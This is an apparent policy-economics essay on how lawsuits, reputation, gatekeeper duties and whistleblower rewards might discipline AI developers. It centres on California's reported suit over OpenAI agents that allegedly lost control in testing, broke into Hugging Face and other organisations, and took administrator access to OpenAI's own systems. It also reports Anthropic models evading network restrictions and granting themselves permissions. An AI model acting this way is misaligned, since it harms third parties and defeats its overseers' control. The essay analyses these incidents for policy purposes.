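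More states could follow California. On 3 August, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). The coalition believes the company may have broken consumer protection and privacy laws (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

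Some of the lawsuits against OpenAI are unrelated to the attack and shouldn't be counted in its cost. Eight other states sued in October over claims that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others, and more than 30 suits concern a mass shooting in British Columbia. In its own suit, Florida accuses the company and Altman of concealing ChatGPT's dangers from the public, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

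Hugging Face doesn't appear to have publicly claimed any compensation, and it worked with OpenAI to respond to the attack. Other victims might still make claims. OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems, and California alleges that some of the agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

### Two minutes' revenue, or 18 days'

California is asking for $2,500 for each violation. If each of the 80 losses of control counts as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000. A company with $50bn of yearly revenue takes in that much in about two minutes.

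The state wants the penalty from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, which would double the total to $400,000. But the total depends far more on what counts as a violation than on the number of defendants. A court might count each of the roughly 700 agents that allegedly took part in the attack or, under the claim about misleading statements, each person OpenAI misled. Nobody has established how many people that would be, so the last row of this table assumes one million.

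| What counts as one violation | Number | Penalty for each defendant | Time OpenAI takes to bring in that much revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control in testing | 80 | $200,000 | 2 minutes |
| Each agent in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $1.75m | 18 minutes |
| Each Californian misled | 1,000,000 | $2.5bn | 18 days |

California courts have accepted large counts of violations before. In a case about Johnson & Johnson's pelvic mesh implants, they treated each misleading communication as a separate violation, and at only $1,250 each, the penalty came to $302m.

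The claim about misleading statements could therefore cost OpenAI much more than the claim about its agents' behaviour. This would give developers a strong incentive not to make false promises about safety, but they could respond by making fewer promises instead of running safer tests.

The state also got its count of 80 from OpenAI. A developer that kept poor records of its agents' behaviour couldn't have supplied such a number, which illustrates Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages developers from investigating their own systems.

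California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Those profits may be hard to identify, since OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9bn in the third quarter of 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which cites CNBC. The state might argue that OpenAI profited by saving money on safeguards, but it would have to estimate the savings.

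The request for a court order could do more for safety than any other part of the suit. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the order would force OpenAI to monitor its systems and test them in secure environments. Unlike a penalty, the order would apply before the next accident, whether or not OpenAI expected to be caught. It would bind only OpenAI, though some American legislators have proposed independent security audits for every developer of the most powerful models.

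### Customers and investors

OpenAI's revenue rose sharply after the attack became public. The attack came early in the third quarter, so that quarter's revenue mostly reflects what customers did after they knew about it.

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly revenue | Nearly $7bn (April to June) | $10bn (July to September) |
| Adjusted operating loss for the quarter | $10.1bn | $10.9bn |
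| Valuation | $852bn (March) | $1.25tn (November) |
| Money raised in the funding round | $122bn | $15bn |

These figures are uncertain. An unnamed person gave Bloomberg the $10bn figure, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and the previous quarter's figure is calculated from the growth rate that person gave. *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (Dina, 2026) put OpenAI's revenue at nearly $70bn a year at the start of October. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, later said on the record that annualised revenue had been close to $50bn at the end of September. Annualised revenue is partly a projection from recent use, so people can calculate it differently, but $20bn is a large discrepancy.

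Customers also had good reasons to spend more. OpenAI launched GPT-6 in September, users liked it, and the company had been cutting prices aggressively. Revenue might have grown even faster without the attack. Customers who left OpenAI would probably have gone to Anthropic, its main rival. But Anthropic's revenue rose by about 47% in the same quarter, against nearly 50% at OpenAI, so few customers seem to have switched because of the attack.

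This mostly fits the evidence from other industries, where customers rarely punish a company for harming strangers. But OpenAI's customers also had a selfish reason to worry, because its agents might break into their networks next. They seem to have either trusted OpenAI to fix the problem or decided that a better model was worth the risk. Interfax-Ukraine reports that the number of paying ChatGPT users rose to about 100 million. OpenAI may have lost some customers, but apparently not enough to stop this growth.

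Growth then stopped. Annualised revenue was still about $50bn at the end of November, nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook, according to unnamed people cited by the Hindustan Times. They largely blamed GPT-6.2's disappointing debut, but OpenAI didn't release that model until 17 November, so it can't explain a weak October. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra might explain some of the weakness, because it left OpenAI without the new model it had planned to sell that month. If so, the attack may have cost OpenAI some revenue indirectly, by making it more reluctant to release a model that went beyond its instructions.

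OpenAI hoped to raise up to $30bn at a valuation of $1.4tn, but the round ended at $15bn. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the first part of the round. OpenAI has also put off selling shares to the public until 2027. The Hindustan Times reports that investors were worried about OpenAI's finances and about AI shares in general, and doesn't mention the attack as a reason.

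A reputational loss could easily be hidden in these numbers. The average loss among British firms that wronged their own customers or investors was 2.31%, which would be about $29bn for a company worth $1.25tn. OpenAI's valuation fell $150bn short of its target, so even a $29bn loss would be impossible to distinguish from the effect of investors' other concerns.

### What OpenAI spent on its own response

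OpenAI's response probably cost it more than the lowest penalty, $200,000. According to Infobae, Altman said that the company moved a quarter of its product engineers to safety and security work. As a hypothetical example, 200 engineers who each cost $1m a year would cost $50m over three months, which is 250 times that penalty. OpenAI would also lose whatever those engineers would otherwise have built.

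OpenAI also worked with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check what its models had done, according to its 29 July update (OpenAI, 2026). The pause in its large training run lasted until 28 August. The cost of the pause is hard to estimate because OpenAI could presumably use some of the idle processors for other work, but it gave rivals time to catch up.

OpenAI had reasons to do much of this even if nobody sued. According to Stanciuc, California alleges that agents obtained administrator access to key OpenAI systems, including the one that stores the company's passwords and keys. Any developer would want to stop that, even if it didn't care about harm to Hugging Face.

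Yet OpenAI had the same private reasons in the weeks before the attack, when it missed or failed to act on the warning signs. Its largest known response came after the attack was public, when it also had to satisfy attorneys general and reporters. This suggests the private reasons weren't enough, though OpenAI may not have understood how serious the signs were. Altman said he learned the scale of the attack from a message by a member of his security team, who wrote that he had never seen anything like it.

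### How Anthropic and Meta fared

Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their systems, like OpenAI's, broke into other people's computers. On 30 July Anthropic announced that its models had breached three organisations during faulty tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

Investors were still eager to buy Anthropic's shares in November, reportedly ordering six times as many as were available (Bloomberg Law). The $83 offer price was above the original range of $70 to $78 (The Korea Times, *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The offering raised a record $81.3bn (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares ended their first day 17% above the offer price (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). They later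 fell below $83 for a time, then recovered to about 45% above that price.

Anthropic had warned these investors in its filing that models had got around network restrictions and given themselves permissions nobody had granted. But it disclosed this before the shares began trading, so there is no earlier price to compare with, and investors might have paid more for a company with no such history. Orders can also overstate demand, because investors who expect to receive only a fraction of what they ask for often ask for more than they want.

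Anthropic has also been sued, by advocacy groups that accuse it and other developers of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). California's case against OpenAI, by contrast, is about attacks that have already happened.

The difference in treatment may reflect the scale of the incidents, since Anthropic's first announcement named three victims and OpenAI has warned dozens. It may also reflect that Anthropic said it found its own breaches, while OpenAI learned about its most famous one from the victim. If regulators treat more leniently those developers who report their own accidents, developers have a reason to look for them. Two or three companies are too few to show that regulators are doing this.

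### If nobody had known whose agents they were

Outsiders revealed only some of the incidents. Hugging Face discovered the attack on itself, and CNA reports that AI companies disclosed some other breakouts only after independent researchers found them. There is no public count of the incidents outsiders found, but the number must be well below the total because OpenAI told California about more incidents than outsiders had discovered.

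Dozens of organisations learned only from OpenAI that its agents had been in their systems. If the developer had been anonymous, Hugging Face would still have known it had been attacked, but most of these organisations might never have learned who had broken in, or even that anyone had. No one would have given the state a list of more than 80 incidents, and researchers who found an unfamiliar agent on a website might not have connected it with the other incidents.

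The legal costs would mostly have disappeared too. California's complaint names 100 "Does", a legal term for defendants the state hasn't yet identified. This lets a state sue before it knows everyone responsible, but it can't collect $2,500 from a Doe until it identifies them. Investors in an anonymous project could still have withdrawn their money if they knew their developer was responsible, but most customers wouldn't have known which product to avoid.

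An anonymous developer would still have wanted to repair its own systems and stop its agents from taking its passwords. It would have had little selfish reason to warn the other victims, and a warning could have helped investigators find the developer.

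## Can reputation discipline sellers nobody can identify?

An anonymous developer can still have customers, and customers can remember a pseudonym without knowing who is behind it. Illegal online markets are a good test of how well reputation disciplines anonymous sellers. Many of these sellers have few scruples, they hide from the police, and their buyers can't sue them. If buyers still mostly get what they pay for, the reason is unlikely to be the law or goodwill.

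### When honesty pays

Suppose a pseudonymous seller makes a profit of 1 in every period, for as long as customers trust it. Future profits are worth less to the seller than present ones, because it would rather have the money now and because the business may not survive. Economists represent this with a discount factor, δ, the value today of a profit of 1 in the next period. If δ is 0.9, staying honest is worth

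1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

If the seller cheats, it takes a sum G once and nobody trades with it again. With a profit of π per period, it therefore stays honest as long as

π / (1 − δ) ≥ G

In this example, the seller absconds when it can take more than 10 at once.

The result depends heavily on how long the seller expects to last. If a police campaign lowers δ to 0.5, honesty is worth only 2, so policing can make criminals less honest with their customers. A seller that knows it is in its last period stands to lose only that period's profit of 1.

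The condition also assumes that a seller that cheats can't start again. If it could reopen under a new name with a business worth 6, it would gain by cheating whenever it could take more than 4.

### Ratings on drug markets

Silk Road, the first large anonymous drug market, ran from February 2011 to October 2013. It looked much like eBay, but buyers and sellers used software to hide their locations and bitcoin for payment. A seller could keep a buyer's money and send nothing, or send something much worse than advertised.

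Przepiorka, Norbutas and Corten (2017), in *Order without Law*, used records of Silk Road transactions to test whether buyers' ratings affected sellers' later success. Although no court enforced these sales, sellers with a better rating history charged higher prices and sold their drugs faster than sellers with a bad history or none.

Well-rated sellers may also have charged more because their drugs or advertisements were better. A cleaner test became possible in 2015, when Evolution, one of the two dominant markets, suddenly disappeared and its sellers had to start again without their ratings on its rival, Agora. Eschenbaum and Liebert (2021), in *Dealing with Uncertainty*, recognised these sellers by the public encryption keys on their accounts. The sellers' prices fell by up to 9% on average and recovered after about three months, roughly the time a new seller needed to earn a high rating.

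Losing a rating cost the average seller about $4,800 in revenue, which is roughly what a ruined reputation costs. A seller who could collect much more than that for drugs it never sent might therefore profit by cheating and reopening under a new name. The true cost is probably higher, because the seller would also need a new encryption key and would lose any regular customers who recognised the old one.

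Most sellers on online drug markets don't seem to have cheated. *The Economic Functioning of Online Drugs Markets* (Bhaskar, Linacre and Machin, 2017) covers more than 1.5 million rated drug sales from five markets. Only about 1% to 3% of ratings were negative, depending on the market. If 10% of a seller's ratings in one month were bad, the seller's sales were about 20% lower the next month. Sellers with poor records were also more likely to leave the market.

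They also compared these ratings with purchases by undercover American police, who had the drugs tested. About 8% of street heroin purchases and 7% of cocaine purchases were rip-offs, while buyers gave bad ratings to 1% to 4% of online purchases of the same drugs. This comparison makes the online markets look somewhat better than they are, because few online buyers can have their drugs tested. *Trust in Cryptomarkets for Illicit Drugs* points out that dishonest sellers can also open false accounts and write their own good reviews.

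Later research is more mixed on whether reputation raises prices. *The Risk Creates the Reward* (Holtkamp, Duxbury and Haynie, 2025) cites a review in which a good reputation raised prices overall, but about 41% of the studies found no effect or a negative one. In the paper's own data, from a successor to Silk Road, ratings affected prices more for drugs such as heroin than for prescription drugs, whose markings and packaging buyers could check in photographs. We would expect this if buyers pay for reputation mainly when they can't judge the product themselves.

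Reputation also seems to matter for goods other than drugs. Taylor (2026) studied 43,208 listings from the market AlphaBay in the master's thesis *Rain Drop, Drop Top, Putting These Pounds in Your Mailbox* and found that higher ratings went with higher prices for nearly all types of product, including counterfeit goods, fraud services and software.

Many sellers, though, don't stay long enough to have many future sales to lose. Christin's *Traveling the Silk Road* (2012) found that most Silk Road sellers disappeared within about three months of arriving, though 112 sellers were there throughout the study.

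### Operators who vanished with the money

Many markets reduced cheating by sellers through escrow, in which the market's operator held the buyer's payment until the drugs arrived. But the buyer and seller then both had to trust the operator.

The operator could be much more tempted to cheat than any one seller. Christin estimated that Silk Road's sellers took in about $1.2m a month and its operators about $92,000 in commission. If payments stayed in escrow for half a month on average (an invented figure), the operators would be holding $600,000 of other people's money at any time, or about six and a half months' commission.

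Whether a market operator who cares only about money should steal what they hold for customers depends on how long they expect to stay in business. If the market has a 10% chance of closing each month, future commission is worth about ten months' income, which is more than they could steal, so they stay honest. At a 20% chance, it is worth about five months' income, which is less than they could steal, so they take the money. Drug markets rarely lasted longer than a year, according to Norbutas, Corten and Ruiter's *Reputation transferability across contexts* (2020), so many operators were probably close to the point where stealing became more profitable.

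Several of them did take it:

| Market | Closed | What happened to users' money |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep Marketplace | Late 2013 | The operators took it |
| Black Market Reloaded | Late 2013 | Users had time to withdraw it |
| Evolution | March 2015 | The operators took it |
| Agora | August 2015 | Users had time to withdraw it |
| Nucleus | March 2016 | The operators took it |

Evolution was the largest market and was known for its stability and professionalism. Its operators blocked withdrawals, blamed technical difficulties, and took the site offline within a week. Eschenbaum and Liebert put the theft at about 130,000 bitcoins, then worth $34m, while Bhaskar and colleagues cite more than $12m.

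Evolution's sellers had fewer bad ratings than those on most rival markets, so buyers could learn little about the people running the site from their good experience with sellers. Evolution claimed to offer a safer kind of escrow, in which two of the three parties (the buyer, the seller and the market) had to agree before anyone could move the money. This would have made the operators' theft much harder, but traders rarely used it, possibly because it was more trouble.

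The two markets that gave the money back are harder to explain. An operator that is about to close has no future commissions to protect, and Bhaskar and colleagues call Black Market Reloaded's behaviour an "almost inexplicable display of 'honour among thieves'". Agora's operators said they planned to return after improving their security, so they may have been protecting a future business. Some criminals may also dislike stealing from their customers.

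Within three months of Evolution vanishing, the remaining markets combined were at least as big as the whole market had been before. Theft by one operator therefore did little lasting damage to its competitors, so they had less reason to watch each other than nuclear operators do.

### Ransomware groups and their promises

Ransomware groups also need their victims to trust them. They lock a victim's files, often steal copies, and then promise to unlock the files and delete the copies if the victim pays. Victims have little reason to pay a group known to break its word.

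Estimates of how often paying a ransom works differ. Coveware, a company that negotiates with ransomware groups for victims, reported that 98% of companies that paid in the last quarter of 2019 received a working decryption tool, and that they recovered 97% of their data on average. In a 2021 survey by the security company Sophos, organisations that had paid got back 65% of their data on average, and only 8% got all of it.

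Part of the gap may come from what each company measured, since a tool can work and still leave some files damaged. Coveware also knows which groups have cheated before and can advise its clients not to pay them. If that advice contributes to the gap, the gap is partly evidence that reputation works for victims who have access to the groups' records.

Deleting stolen data is different, because the victim can't see whether it has happened. In February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency announced that it had infiltrated the cybercrime group LockBit. The Record reported that the agency found some of the data on LockBit's systems belonged to victims who had paid.

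The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, published that May, went further, stating that LockBit did not routinely delete data after victims paid. It also described numerous cases in which the decryption tool failed and nobody helped the victim. The agency has a reason to make LockBit look bad, because it wants victims to stop paying, but it had taken control of the group's systems and could see what was on them.

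LockBit rented its software to other hackers, known as affiliates, who carried out the attacks. Even the affiliates didn't know that LockBit was keeping the data, according to the headline of *Did LockBit really delete your data if you paid them?* (2024). LockBit could therefore keep its reputation for deleting data even though it broke its promise to do so, because neither its victims nor its affiliates could check.

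LockBit's public apologies weren't reliable either. After an affiliate attacked a children's hospital in December 2022, the group apologised, gave the hospital a free decryption tool and said it had expelled the attacker, a step meant to protect future victims. But the affiliate stayed until the police operation and built 127 attacks.

Of the 194 affiliates that the agency identified, up to 114 had paid thousands to join and apparently never received a ransom. The number of active affiliates later fell to 69, but this was after the police operation had exposed the group and its records.

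A large enough payment can also lead a group to cheat its own partners. In March 2024 Krebs on Security reported that an affiliate of the BlackCat group claimed to have attacked Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical payments. The affiliate said BlackCat had received a $22m ransom and kept all of it, including the affiliate's share. BlackCat then shut down. If the affiliate was telling the truth, BlackCat valued the $22m more than its future business, and the affiliate still had the stolen data.

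### AI models for criminals

Much of the AI that criminals buy isn't what the seller claims. *Malla* (Lin, Cui, Liao and Wang, 2024) examined 212 malicious AI services and found only eight underlying models. Many sellers were evidently reselling access to someone else's model. The WormGPT clones that TechRepublic described similarly relied on xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral.

In February 2026, Google's Threat Intelligence Group described a toolkit called Xanthorox, whose seller advertised it as a custom AI that kept its users' activity private. The group found that it ran on several commercial products, including Google's Gemini. A buyer might not notice a difference in quality, but would be sending those companies evidence of a crime, which they could give to the police. As with LockBit's stolen data, the seller could lie most easily about what customers couldn't see.

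Some of these products work. Unit 42 tested a later WormGPT in 2025 and found it could produce working malicious code. It sold for about $50 a month, or $220 for lifetime access. A lifetime customer pays more than four months' fees upfront and has no later payments to withhold if the product gets worse. After that, the seller has a financial reason to keep the service running only if it cares what future customers think.

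Reputation also works only if nobody else can use the seller's name. On the drug markets, an encryption key could show that two accounts belonged to the same seller. The WormGPT name had no such protection, so a buyer who had heard good things about the original could easily have paid an imitator for a different product.

No study appears to have measured how ratings affect sales of criminal AI services, as Przepiorka and colleagues did for drugs. But most of the producers whom 10a Labs found removing safeguards from open-weight models published only one such model, which suggests that reputation may do little to discipline them. Some may publish others under different names, but someone who uses a pseudonym only once has almost no reason to protect its reputation. The producer whom Venice.ai commissioned is an exception.

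### Whom a good name protects

Reputation can give a seller that plans to stay in business a reason to make its AI controllable. Suppose a pseudonymous seller earns $10,000 a month from an AI agent for fraudsters. With a monthly discount factor of 0.9, its name is worth $100,000. If the agent sometimes emptied its users' own bank accounts, the users would warn each other and leave. The seller would spend $20,000 to fix the fault if it expected to lose the business otherwise.

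As with named companies, reputation does little to protect third parties. If an agent empties only the accounts its users choose, the seller's rating goes up, because the users can rate the seller and the victims can't. A ransomware victim has slightly more influence because the group wants it to pay, but the patients whose records were in the stolen files don't have that influence.

Customers might still object to harm that led the police to them. But if they left, this seller would lose at most $100,000, whether its agent had done $1m of damage or $1bn. The value of a pseudonym limits this penalty, just as a developer's assets limit what a court can collect.

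A group that builds an AI for its own attacks, or a government that develops one in secret, has no sales to lose. This means π is zero in the formula, so a good reputation with customers is worth nothing to either of them.

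## Who can be given a reason to stop an unknown developer?

A developer that sells nothing has no customers to lose, but it may still fear punishment. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974) assumes that offenders weigh their gain from an offence against the expected penalty, which is the probability of punishment multiplied by its size. On this view, a government can make up for catching fewer offenders by imposing larger fines on those it catches. Friedman (1981) quotes Richard Posner's rule that the fine should equal the harm divided by the probability that the offender will have to pay.

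Fines have the same limit as damages, because the offender can't pay more than it owns. If a hidden developer with $2bn would save $100m by skipping safety work, the chance of punishment must be above 5% ($100m / $2bn) before any fine, however large, outweighs the saving. More generally, fines can deter a developer only if

p > G / A

where p is the probability of punishment, G is what the developer gains from the offence, and A is again the value of its reachable assets.

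The threat of prison also depends on p. Huang notes in a University of Chicago dissertation that imprisoning someone costs the state more than collecting a fine. If a moderate offence already brings the heaviest sentence, the offender has no reason to stop short of a worse offence. People who enjoy risk tend to respond more to a higher chance of conviction than to a harsher punishment, and someone who secretly builds a dangerous AI may well be one of them.

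The state therefore has to either raise p, which is expensive, or give someone it can identify a reason to stop the developer.

### Making suppliers responsible

In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) examined when the law should impose "gatekeeper liability", which punishes private parties who could have disrupted someone else's misconduct by refusing to cooperate. For example, a company that wants to sell shares to the public needs an auditor to check its accounts, so an honest auditor can prevent a fraud by refusing to approve them.

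Becker's formula works better on a gatekeeper, which has a known address and usually plenty of money. For example, a cloud provider could save $1m a year by not checking its customers. Inspectors can notice this without finding the hidden developer. If their chance of noticing is 10% a year, a $20m fine costs the provider an expected $2m a year, so checking is cheaper.

A gatekeeper can stop misconduct only if it can detect the misconduct and withhold something the wrongdoer needs, and if the wrongdoer can't easily find another gatekeeper. Kraakman's later survey, *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (1998), stresses the last condition for deliberate misconduct, because people who mean to do wrong will look for a supplier that doesn't ask questions.

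| Gatekeeper | Can it detect a dangerous developer? | Can it withhold what the developer needs? | Can the developer go elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Partly, from payments and the amount of computing | Yes, at any time | Yes, to a laxer provider or to its own chips |
| Chip seller | Rarely, once the first buyer resells | Mostly before the sale | With difficulty, through resellers and smugglers |
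| Model host | Often, for public uploads | Only future downloads | Very easily |

Cloud providers best meet the first two conditions. A provider can't easily tell what a customer is computing, but it can see that an unfamiliar company has rented a thousand processors for three months, and it can switch them off. Chip sellers are harder to replace because few companies make the best chips. A model host such as Hugging Face could find most of the uncensored models on its site, since 10a Labs found thousands of them from outside. But it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

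A developer can replace a gatekeeper more easily than it might seem if gatekeepers only have to refuse service. Suppose each of ten cloud providers has a 90% chance of recognising and refusing a dangerous developer, independently of the others. A developer that applied to all ten would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of being accepted by at least one. If providers also had to report suspicious applicants, the authorities would have a 90% chance of learning about the developer from its first application. Huang distinguishes the duty to refuse from the duty to report, and thinks reporting matters more where the state can deter misconduct by raising sanctions.

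Visible checks also tend to drive wrongdoers elsewhere instead of stopping them. Huang compares such checks to a levee that sends the flood to the opposite bank. Hidden precautions avoid this problem. Car thieves can't tell which cars contain a LoJack, a concealed tracking device, so the device also protects cars that don't have one. A cloud provider could make some of its checks random and keep the details secret.

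### Why gatekeepers look away

*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) points out that gatekeepers earn money from the clients they are supposed to watch, and may try harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing. Harsher liability doesn't necessarily fix this, because it can discourage gatekeepers, as it can developers, from looking for problems. Kraakman's survey describes employers that avoid monitoring their staff for this reason.

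Strict liability can also drive away harmless customers. Suppose one customer in 10,000 will cause $100m of harm, and the provider can't tell which. The provider must add $10,000 to every customer's bill to cover the expected cost. Harmless customers with small projects then leave, while the dangerous one may be willing to pay. A rule that punishes only careless providers avoids most of that surcharge, but someone has to specify which checks are sufficient.

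### Who is renting the computers?

American rules already require chip sellers and data centres to ask about their customers, although the main aim is to keep computing power from China and certain other countries.

For several years, Chinese companies that couldn't legally buy the most advanced American chips could apparently rent them in places such as Malaysia and Singapore. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how chip imports rose there after the United States tightened its export controls. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that enforces the controls, now says these rentals have been illegal since 2023.

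A new BIS rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will give companies from the restricted countries remote access to a large amount of computing power. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, at one data centre or several linked ones. An Nvidia H100, a powerful chip from 2022, is rated at about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold.

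At 40% of their maximum speed, 760 H100s could carry out about 8 × 10²³ calculations in a month, more than twice what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. They would need more than ten years to reach the 10²⁶ calculations that California uses to define a frontier model. A threshold of 760 H100s would therefore catch an attempt to train a leading model, but not most attempts to modify one.

Suppliers have to ask whether a foreign data centre's customers come from the restricted countries. If the data centre refuses to answer or can't, and the supplier doesn't resolve the doubt, BIS presumes that the supplier knew they did. This makes it risky for suppliers to avoid asking, and puts anonymous developers at a disadvantage even if nobody suspects them of anything. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that companies may also need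 to know their customers' customers, and that their existing contracts may not entitle them to this information.

The rule may face a legal challenge. BIS had previously advised that export controls did not cover providing computing power, because the provider doesn't send the customer any goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported a bill to extend its authority, apparently because it thought it needed the extension.

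A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register places a similar condition on some chip exports to China. The recipient must have "rigorous" procedures for identifying customers and preventing unauthorised remote access. The rule therefore relies on a gatekeeper in the country whose access the United States wants to limit.

None of these rules would identify an anonymous developer from, say, Belgium who answered the questions about China truthfully. A 2024 Commerce Department proposal came closer. It would have required American cloud providers to record the names, addresses and payment details of all their foreign customers, and to report those who might be training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. CDT's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* supported the aim but objected that a privacy law forbids some of these disclosures without a subpoena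 or other legal process. The department doesn't appear to have finalised the proposal.

### Where are the chips?

A chip seller can check its buyer's name and still lose track of the chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1bn of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. Typically, a shell company in a third country buys the chips legally, relabels them, ships them on and disappears.

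One remedy is to verify roughly where a chip is. A server at a known location sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with an identity that is very hard to forge. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 km away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer.

The Chip Security Act would require a safeguard of this kind. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. That version didn't require companies to add location tracking or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to add the bill to the annual defence package, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on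 Nvidia, chip sales* that exported chips would need either location tracking or a way to monitor inventory.

Nvidia and other companies had argued through an industry group that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. The week the bill advanced, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its software, which can track processors for government audits. Nvidia may have changed its position because of the threat of a law, but it was also under political pressure over its handling of export controls.

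Even perfect tracking shows only where a chip is, not who is using it or for what, so it would not detect a secret project in a permitted country.

### What banks' customer checks achieved

Banks have had this kind of duty for decades. They must identify their customers and report suspicious transactions, or risk large fines. TD Bank agreed to pay about $3bn in 2024 after American prosecutors found that it had let criminals launder hundreds of millions of dollars.

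The checks don't seem to catch much criminal money. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that governments seized or froze less than 1% of the criminal money that passed through the financial system. LexisNexis Risk Solutions put the worldwide cost of complying with financial-crime rules at about $206bn in 2023, though it sells compliance software and so gains from making the problem look big.

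Seizures understate the benefit, because some criminals give up and others have to pay professional launderers. But direct evidence also shows that wrongdoers can find careless gatekeepers. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and emailed thousands of firms around the world that set up companies for clients. Almost half of the firms that replied didn't ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for none at all. Firms in tax havens followed the rules better than those in rich countries such as the United States.

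Strict checks also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Huang describes how each bank gains by being slightly stricter than its rivals, because criminals then go to the rivals, which become stricter in turn. Some banks have left Caribbean countries instead of checking customers there. People whom banks consider risky lose access to accounts, which can keep them poor. This harm doesn't fall on the banks or the regulators.

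Computing power should be easier to monitor than money. A bank has to notice a few suspicious payments among millions, whereas a cloud provider has relatively few customers who rent 760 advanced chips at once. At $2 per chip per hour, such a customer would pay about $1.1m a month, enough to justify a visit from the provider. A developer could try to avoid notice by splitting its training between providers, as criminals split large deposits to stay under reporting thresholds, but slow connections between the data centres would make the training harder.

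### Paying people who know

The people who work on a secret project know about it, even if its suppliers don't. If each of 50 employees independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. With five employees, the chance is 10%, so a developer that replaced most of its staff with AI would be harder to expose.

Several American programmes compensate informants for risking their careers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays them 10–30% of what it collects in cases worth more than $1m. An engineer who would lose $5m in future pay by informing, and who sees a 50% chance of a reward, would need that reward to exceed $10m to expect a gain. To pay that at the top rate of 30%, the SEC would have to collect over $33m.

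Money seems to encourage employees to report wrongdoing. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where they can often claim a share of money recovered for the government, but only 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways, though, and false bills to a government programme may be easier for staff to recognise.

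Tax enforcement offers an example of an insider revealing a secret scheme. A former UBS banker told American authorities how the Swiss bank helped clients hide money. UBS paid $780m in 2009 and later handed over information on more than 4,000 accounts. The banker went to prison for his part in the scheme, then received a $104m reward. People inside a secret AI project may also have broken the law, so a promise of leniency could matter to them as much as a reward.

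Rewards also attract many useless reports. The SEC received more than 18,000 tips in its 2023 financial year and paid 68 people, some of them for tips from earlier years. If rewards come only from fines, they give people little reason to report a poor developer. An informant who exposed a hobbyist with $50,000 would get at most $15,000, so a government that wanted such reports would have to pay for them from its own funds.

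AI laws so far protect whistleblowers but don't reward them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models to retaliate against safety staff who report catastrophic dangers, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Senator Chuck Grassley's proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees and contractors across the United States, but it doesn't appear to have passed. The EU's general whistleblower rules were due to cover breaches of its AI Act from August 2026. A right to keep one's job is worth much less to someone whose employer officially doesn't exist than to someone at a known company.

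### Why paying private regulators by the catch can fail

Governments could also pay private regulators to look for unsafe developers. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which every AI company must hire a private regulator, and compares two ways for the government to pay those regulators. A bounty pays only when the regulator catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" incentive pays unless the government later finds that the regulator missed an unsafe company.

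In their main example, a thorough regulator spends 1 more than a lazy one and has a 60% chance of catching each unsafe company, while a lazy one catches nobody. The government pays 1.2. These are the regulator's resulting profits:

| What the companies do | Bounty, thorough | Bounty, lazy | Vigilant, thorough | Vigilant, lazy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never act safely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
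| Act safely only under a thorough regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

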